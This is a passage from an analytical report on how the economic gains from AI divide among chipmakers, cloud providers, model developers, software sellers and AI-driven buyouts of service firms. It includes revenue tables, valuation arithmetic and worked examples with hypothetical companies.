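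Model developers' sales of their own coding agents then grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, according to Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic. All other sellers of coding tools grew their sales 2.9-fold, to $10 billion, but their share of the market fell from more than three quarters to less than a third. They also depend on their competitors for models. OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor with its models and later reversed the decision, 虎嗅网 reports.

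Cursor's rise shows that an established seller's customers and sales force may not be enough to win a market when users can judge the product for themselves. Later events show that a startup that wins the market may not keep it.

### The fall in software shares

In 2026 investors sold shares in established software companies so heavily that the sell-off was nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service. They feared that AI would replace the programs these companies rent out. Software, the industry closest to AI, is therefore a large exception to the claim that established businesses gain most from AI.

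The fear arises because many companies now use coding agents to build software they would otherwise have bought. The customer saves what the software company loses, and that customer is usually an established firm too.

Menlo Ventures owns shares in Anthropic, so it would prefer that AI not look like a threat to AI buyers' other suppliers. It says 55% of the new spending on AI comes from new budgets. The other 45%, or about $65 billion of the $144 billion increase, comes from money that companies used to spend on software or staff, but Menlo's figure does not show how much came from each. Software companies' share prices reflect what investors expected of them, and the companies' hold on IT and human resources suggests that investors were too pessimistic about some of them.

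### Chips, cloud, models and applications

All these companies pay for computing power. Apoorv Agrawal, an investor at Altimeter Capital, has estimated how AI revenue and gross profit divide among the layers of the industry, from chips to applications. *AI Supercycle Economics Part 1*, by Fighter's World, gives his 2026 estimate as $435 billion of revenue, with chips taking about 70% of that and 79% of gross profit. Two years earlier, total revenue was $90 billion and chips took 83% of it, according to andmaverick's *The AI Stack Isn't Flipping*. The order was reversed in cloud computing, where applications earned the most and chips the least.

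Chip revenue roughly quadrupled, from $75 billion to $305 billion, but its share of the total fell because all other revenue grew more than eightfold, from $15 billion to $130 billion.

| Layer | What it takes in | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About $305 billion in 2026 (Agrawal's estimate) | 79% of the gross profit of all layers |
| Cloud and data centres | More than half of Anthropic's costs; close to half of OpenAI's in 2025 | Not separately known, after very heavy spending on buildings and chips |
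| Models | $27 billion in one quarter for Anthropic and OpenAI together | Operating losses of $14 billion in that quarter |
| Applications | $77 billion a year, including the model developers' own products (Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor) | Gross margins of perhaps 40% |

Chipmakers' profit comes mostly from investment by the big cloud companies, whose capital spending on AI rose from about $235 billion in 2024 to $431 billion in 2025 and is planned to reach $775 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026). A chip bought in 2026 works for five or six years. Spreading the cost of that year's chips over five years would bring it to $61 billion a year and cut the chipmakers' share of Agrawal's total from 70% to about a third, or somewhat more if earlier years' chips were included. The 70% share therefore reflects a building boom, which will last only if customers of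 the finished data centres pay enough to justify building more.

Generative AI has so far brought in much less revenue than its chips cost. The economist Brad DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* compares about $30 billion of revenue from generative AI with $81.6 billion paid to Nvidia. Of the $30 billion, data-centre operators received $22.5 billion and model developers kept $5 billion, which leaves about $2.5 billion for application companies. That is a far smaller share than the $40 in every $100 that Elm kept, although both calculations draw on the same newsletter. The shares probably differ because Elm's figures cover the sale of one application, while DeLong's cover the whole industry, where much of the revenue never passes through an application company.

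Established companies own almost all of the cloud layer. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, calculates from OpenAI's accounts that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. That was more than OpenAI's entire revenue for the year, though Microsoft had to cover its own costs from the money and, as a shareholder, bore part of OpenAI's losses.

### Why estimates of the market differ fortyfold

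*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares four revenue estimates for 2025.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures (Anthropic investor) | $37 billion | What American companies spent on generative AI |
| Sum of sellers' disclosed AI revenue | $100–135 billion | Annualised, worldwide, without chips |
| IDC | $307 billion | AI software, services and related hardware |
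| Gartner | $1,478 billion | All of that, with servers, chips, phones and PCs |

Estimates of AI spending can differ fortyfold without any of them being wrong, because they count different things. Gartner's largest category is smartphones that can run generative AI, at $298 billion. When someone replaces a broken phone with one of these, its whole price counts as AI spending, even if they never use its AI features. Generative AI models, which Anthropic and OpenAI sell, make up $14 billion of Gartner's total, less than 1%.

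The other large cause is that the same money passes through several companies. When Alder pays Elm $100, Elm pays the developer $60 and the developer pays the cloud company $30. The three companies record $190 of revenue in total, but the customer paid only $100. Dubach finds the same overlap on a large scale. About $11 billion of Microsoft's $37 billion in annualised AI revenue also appears in OpenAI's, and $7 billion of Amazon's $15 billion also appears in Anthropic's. Including chips raises sellers' combined revenue from about $131 billion to about $386 billion, but cloud companies buy most of those chips to serve customers already in the count.

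Annualised figures add to the confusion because they treat the latest month or quarter as typical. In a market that grows fivefold in a year, they are much larger than the year's actual sales. Dubach accepts only $63 billion to $73 billion for 2025 when he relies on audited accounts and amounts that executives state to shareholders.

The right measure of who gains is what final customers pay, counting each dollar once. Menlo's figure is the closest of the four in principle, although Menlo has a financial interest in Anthropic. But it covers only one country and excludes AI features that come free with a software subscription.

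### What the valuations can show

Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation is based on expected future profit. For an investor who wants a 10% annual return, that price would require a profit of $175 billion a year if profit never grew, or a starting profit of $87.5 billion if it grew 5% a year forever. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, and its profit is around zero. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes values the company at $1.42 trillion, or $1.27 trillion if it spends more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue doesn't keep up.

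The figure is also uncertain. On the first day of trading the shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion. By the close that value had fallen by $260 billion, without any news about the business. Only one share in eighteen was on sale. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) uses the same closing price but fewer shares, which gives a value $450 billion lower. The difference probably comes from shares that noteholders and employees have a right to but do not yet own.

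Valuations show that investors expect a few AI sellers to keep a great deal of money, although Nordhaus estimated that past innovators kept only about 2% of the gains. Investors also expect established firms to earn much of that money, since Microsoft was worth $3.8 trillion and Nvidia $3.6 trillion on the day Anthropic listed.

Share prices are a much worse measure of what users gain from AI. Suppose ordinary listed companies are worth $50 trillion in total and AI makes each of them worth 3.5% more. That adds $1.75 trillion, as much as Anthropic is worth, but the gain is spread over thousands of companies whose shares can move 3.5% in a week for other reasons. And if competition passes the savings on to customers, as it did with Alder's policyholders, share prices don't rise.

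## Buying or building ordinary businesses around AI

Josh Kushner's venture firm Thrive Capital owns part of OpenAI. In 2025 he set up Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT support firms and sends in its own engineers to rebuild the work around AI. Thrive Holdings now owns more than 70 businesses. In August 2026 it raised more than $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion (Dina, 2026, *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation*).

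Some businesses are hard to classify as either established businesses or standalone AI companies. Thrive Holdings, a young company that exists because of AI, buys established accounting firms. Some startups sell finished legal work or answer customer calls instead of selling software. OpenAI and Anthropic have set up ventures that place engineers inside client firms.

Investors still put far more money into companies that develop AI models than into buying service firms to rebuild around AI. SoftBank, one of the three leaders of the Thrive Holdings round, has committed more than $64 billion to OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Thrive Holdings Raises $2 Billion to Buy and Rewire Services Firms*. The venture firm General Catalyst raised about $8 billion in 2024 and set aside $1.5 billion for its "creation" strategy, according to Fortune's *General Catalyst's Hemant Taneja on AI, LPs, and raising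 around $8 billion* (2024). That strategy includes founding companies that buy service firms.

### Why buy the customer?

When Elm sells an insurer a $100 subscription, the insurer keeps any savings above that price. An investor who owns the insurer gets those savings too, at least until competition forces it to pass them on to customers. General Catalyst's *The Future of Services* (2025) adds that American service industries take in more than $6 trillion a year, compared with $370 billion for software. Contrary Research's *The Vertical AI Playbook* cites a similar view from Will Quist, a partner at Slow Ventures, who thinks selling software to old-fashioned industries is often not worth the trouble.

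An owner can also order changes that an outside supplier can only recommend. Elad Gil, who has invested in the buyout company Long Lake, argues in McKinsey's *Elad Gil on the future of AI* that getting people to adopt AI is often harder than building it. He thinks these buyouts try to fit ten years of adoption into six months. The buyer also gets clients and qualified staff that a startup would need years to acquire.

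### What the buyer can earn

Suppose a property manager called Fir takes in $10 million a year. It pays its staff $6 million and spends $3 million on everything else, leaving a profit of $1 million, a 10% margin. An investor buys Fir for six times its profit, or $6 million, and spends another $1 million installing AI. The system cuts labour costs by a fifth, or $1.2 million a year, and costs $200,000 a year to run. Fir's profit doubles to $2 million.

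At the old multiple of six, Fir is now worth $12 million. But the investor has combined it with dozens of similar firms, and buyers often pay a higher multiple for a large group, especially one they expect to grow. At ten times profit, Fir is worth $20 million. The table excludes interest and the profit Fir earns before the sale.

| | No AI | AI, same fees | AI, fees 5% lower | AI, fees 10% lower |
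|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10.0m | $10.0m | $9.5m | $9.0m |
| Yearly profit | $1.0m | $2.0m | $1.5m | $1.0m |
| Profit margin | 10% | 20% | 16% | 11% |
| Investor's gain, selling at 6 times profit | $0 | $5m | $2m | −$1m |
| Investor's gain, selling at 10 times profit | $4m | $13m | $8m | $3m |

With unchanged fees and a multiple of ten, the investor gains $13 million. AI alone would have produced $5 million of that, and the higher multiple alone would have produced $4 million. The remaining $4 million comes from applying the higher multiple to the extra profit.

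If clients demand 10% lower fees, they get the whole saving. The investor still makes $3 million, but only because of the higher multiple, and it would have made more without AI. Fir's margin still rises from 10% to 11%, so a higher margin doesn't necessarily mean that the owner earns more. If rivals' AI would have forced fees down anyway, though, Fir, like Birch, would have been worse off without AI.

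Fees may hold up better in some trades than in others. Thomson Reuters has published the argument that AI will reduce revenue at accounting firms that mainly prepare returns and other required filings, while firms that add good advice can widen their margins. In a survey by the American trade body CAI (2026), three quarters of property management firms had kept at least 95% of their clients over the past year, which suggests that clients rarely leave to save a little money.

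General Catalyst's companies often aim for margins of 30% to 40%. With unchanged fees and revenue, Fir would have to cut its labour costs by 37% to reach a 30% margin, and by 53% to reach 40%. General Catalyst reports that AI has made Long Lake's property-management staff 25% to 30% more productive, which means the same work takes 20% to 23% less labour, about what the example assumes. The rest of the margin increase would have to come from growth, higher fees or much more automation.

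### Paying for the gain in advance

Long Lake, founded in 2023, bought American Express Global Business Travel (Amex GBT), which arranges business trips for companies, for about $6.3 billion including debt. The deal closed on 1 October 2026, according to TourMaG's *Amex GBT rachetée par Long Lake, spécialisée dans l'IA*. A broker quoted in Business Travel News Europe's *Long Lake's transformation plan for Amex GBT will take years* put the price at almost 12 times EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which implies annual EBITDA of a little over $525 million.

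Long Lake paid 60% more for Amex GBT than the previous day's share price. S&P Global's *Long Lake's €5.39B takeover of Amex GBT tops European M&A activity* (2026) reports that American Express expected about $1.5 billion for its 30% stake, so all the shares cost roughly $5 billion. About $1.9 billion of that was the premium, which went to Amex GBT's old shareholders before Long Lake had changed anything. To earn the premium back, Long Lake has to raise the company's EBITDA by about 30%, assuming the company is still valued at the same multiple of EBITDA.

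The owners of an established business can thus take much of the expected gain from AI when they sell. In the example, Fir's owners received only $6 million, but rival investors who all planned to resell at a multiple of ten could have bid the price up to $19 million. Alder and Birch would bid away the gain from buying Cedar in the same way.

### What the buyers have reported

Most published results come from the buyers or their investors. The table separates the results they report from their goals.

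| Company | Businesses bought | Reported result | Still a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrive Holdings | More than 70 accounting and IT firms | 31% less time spent on tax preparation in a pilot | Using the tax system at its other accounting firms |
| Long Lake | 31, including Amex GBT | Yearly growth in property management up from 0–5% to over 20% | Several years of changes at Amex GBT |
| Dwelly | Six British letting agencies by August 2025 | EBITDA margins doubled at agencies that use its full system | Further purchases |
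| Titan | RFA, an IT provider with more than 400 clients | Setting up a new user takes minutes instead of weeks | Further purchases |

The Dwelly result and Titan's faster set-up are General Catalyst's claims, and the growth figure comes from Long Lake's chief executive, Alex Taubman. The Titan purchases began with $74 million from General Catalyst's creation fund, according to Private Equity Wire's *General Catalyst backs AI-driven IT services platform Titan with $74m investment*. Only the Dwelly result concerns profit, and it covers only the agencies that have gone furthest.

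Thrive Holdings' accounting arm, Current, was called Crete Professionals Alliance until June 2026. It has more than 2,000 employees and over $500 million in annual revenue, and the announcement of its new name gives no profit figure. In its first tax season, the AI system processed 7,000 returns, about three and a half per employee, so any effect on Current's profit was probably small. One accountant cut her preparation time from 180 hours to 15 and used the hours saved to phone every client. The calls earn Current money only if clients stay longer, buy more or accept higher fees. Dina points out that nobody has audited Thrive's figures and that none has a published baseline, including the claim by Shield, Thrive's IT arm, that it resolves help-desk requests 36 times faster.

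In the CAI survey, only 2% of property-management firms had an AI programme with a measurable return, and 37% did not use AI. Yet 14% had increased the number of communities they manage by more than 20% in a year, and 16% had operating margins of at least 20%. Long Lake's growth is therefore unusual but not unheard of among firms that mostly make little use of AI. The comparison is rough because Taubman did not say how he measured growth, and a third of the surveyed firms did not disclose their margins.

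Investors are already funding this approach without waiting for better evidence. *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that buys about one small software firm a week. On 1 December, *Aries Global secures $500M to accelerate AI transformation across B2B technology businesses* (Tech.eu, 2026) reported another $500 million of financing, led by General Catalyst.

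### Selling the finished work

Eudia sells legal work to companies by subscription, including contract analysis, compliance and checks before a takeover. Crescendo answers customers' questions for other businesses. It charges for each question it resolves instead of for staff hours, according to capitalandclarity's *The General Catalyst Behind $1.5 Billion of AI Roll-Ups*. Such firms compete for the money their clients now spend on outside lawyers or call centres, which is usually far more than they spend on software.

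The seller of finished work also takes on the risk that the AI fails. Suppose a firm charges $3 for each question it resolves. The AI attempts every question for $0.50 each, and a person handles the ones it can't answer for $5 each.

| Questions the AI resolves alone | Average cost per question | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.00 | 67% |
| 80% | $1.50 | 50% |
| 60% | $2.50 | 17% |

General Catalyst says Crescendo can fully automate more than 80% of customer interactions, and that the company's system is raising gross margins to 60–65% or more. At that level, a small change in the AI's success rate has a large effect on profit. So does a price cut, and a rival with the same AI could charge $2. General Catalyst also reports that one regional telecoms company resolved three times as many calls in its first week with Crescendo, because customers had previously given up after busy signals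 and long waits.

Both companies have also bought older businesses. Eudia bought Johnson Hana, which gave it more than 300 legal staff, and Crescendo bought PartnerHero, a call-centre company with 200 customers. These purchases suggest that established firms remain valuable even to startups with good AI that hope to replace them, because buying a firm is faster than recruiting experienced staff and clients. General Catalyst's account does not include either company's profit.

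### Engineers from the model developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to earn more from installing AI. The OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls, started with more than $4 billion from 19 firms led by the investment company TPG, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield*. OpenAI agreed to buy a consultancy, Tomoro, to supply the new company's first 150 or so engineers and deployment specialists. They are to work inside client firms, find where AI helps most and redesign the work around it.

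Anthropic announced its own venture in May 2026 with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. *Anthropic Partners With Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, And Goldman* (Chowdhry, 2026) puts its size at $1.5 billion. The venture, now called Ode with Anthropic, opened in July and soon bought a consultancy (Hornstein, *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*). It can look for clients among the hundreds of companies its backers own.

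Such a venture can charge for its engineers' time, and its clients also pay the developer to use the model. A backer that owns a client also gains if the client becomes more profitable. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's venture as a direct competitor of the largest consulting firms, so it could take part of its revenue from established businesses that sell advice. Its clients may be established firms that gain from the work, but engineers who have rebuilt Alder's claims department could soon do the same for Birch, which would shorten Alder's lead. Both ventures are only months old, and their announcements describe plans, not results for clients.

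### Reasons these buyouts could fail

Buying firms is much quicker than making them work together. The software company Wolters Kluwer (2026) warns that accounting firms that integrate their acquisitions badly wait longer for savings, frustrate staff and disrupt clients. Long Lake agreed to buy Amex GBT while Amex GBT was still absorbing CWT, another travel agency. Taubman has said that staff save time almost as soon as they get the AI, but that the full change takes more than three years.

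Staff can leave, and clients may follow them. L.E.K. Consulting's *HOA Management Services* notes that property managers can easily move to other properties or start their own firms, and that competition among the many small firms could push fees down. Thrive Holdings lets the former owners of its accounting firms keep a stake, which encourages them to stay but also gives them a share of the gain. Amex GBT's technology chief announced his departure while the sale was pending. Its chief executive moved to a post at Long Lake days after the purchase closed, which the company said was planned, according to La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie's *Drew Crawley nommé CEO d'Amex GBT, Paul Abbott rejoint Long Lake* (2026).

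Earlier companies that bought many small firms had mixed results. Loewen borrowed heavily to buy funeral homes and went bankrupt in 1999. U.S. Office Products, which bought office suppliers, went bankrupt in 2001. Waste Management became the largest rubbish collector in the United States partly by buying local ones. H&R Block bought most of the accounting firm McGladrey's business in 1999 and sold it back to the partners in 2011.

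Debt makes a slow start riskier. Long Lake raised $1 billion for the Amex GBT purchase through notes that pay 7.625% a year, according to its law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026). Interest is about $76 million a year whether or not the AI works. Two credit-rating agencies warned that they might downgrade Amex GBT because of the debt it could carry under its new owner.

AI may also shrink the business that the buyer is improving. Cara Whitehill, a travel-industry investor, expects travellers to use AI instead of an agency to find and book trips. Amex GBT could then have higher margins but fewer customers.

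### What would count for or against established firms

If firms like Fir still earn twice their old profit several years after the purchase, with fees unchanged, the buyouts would support the claim that users of AI keep more of the gain than its sellers do. Whether *established* firms gained would depend on the purchase price, because a high price, as at Amex GBT, would give much of the gain to the old owners instead of leaving most of it to the new investors.

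The strongest support would come from established firms that achieved the same results under their existing management. UHY, an American accounting firm, took money from the investment firm Summit Partners at the end of 2024 to expand its use of AI and buy other firms. It has made about 15 acquisitions and combinations since the pandemic, according to Thomson Reuters' *How accounting firm UHY is building a Big Four rival*. If UHY prospers, that would suggest established firms can reorganise with outside money but without an AI company in charge. If only firms with new owners improve, that would suggest the old firms had valuable clients and staff but managers who could not reorganise the work themselves.

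Falling fees would count against the claim, because clients would then get the gain. It would also count against the claim if startups won legal or call-centre work without buying older firms, or if model developers' charges for engineers and models used up most of what their clients saved. The most useful evidence would be the profit of firms bought at least three years earlier, after interest and excluding profit from later acquisitions. General Catalyst and Current leave that figure out of their published claims.
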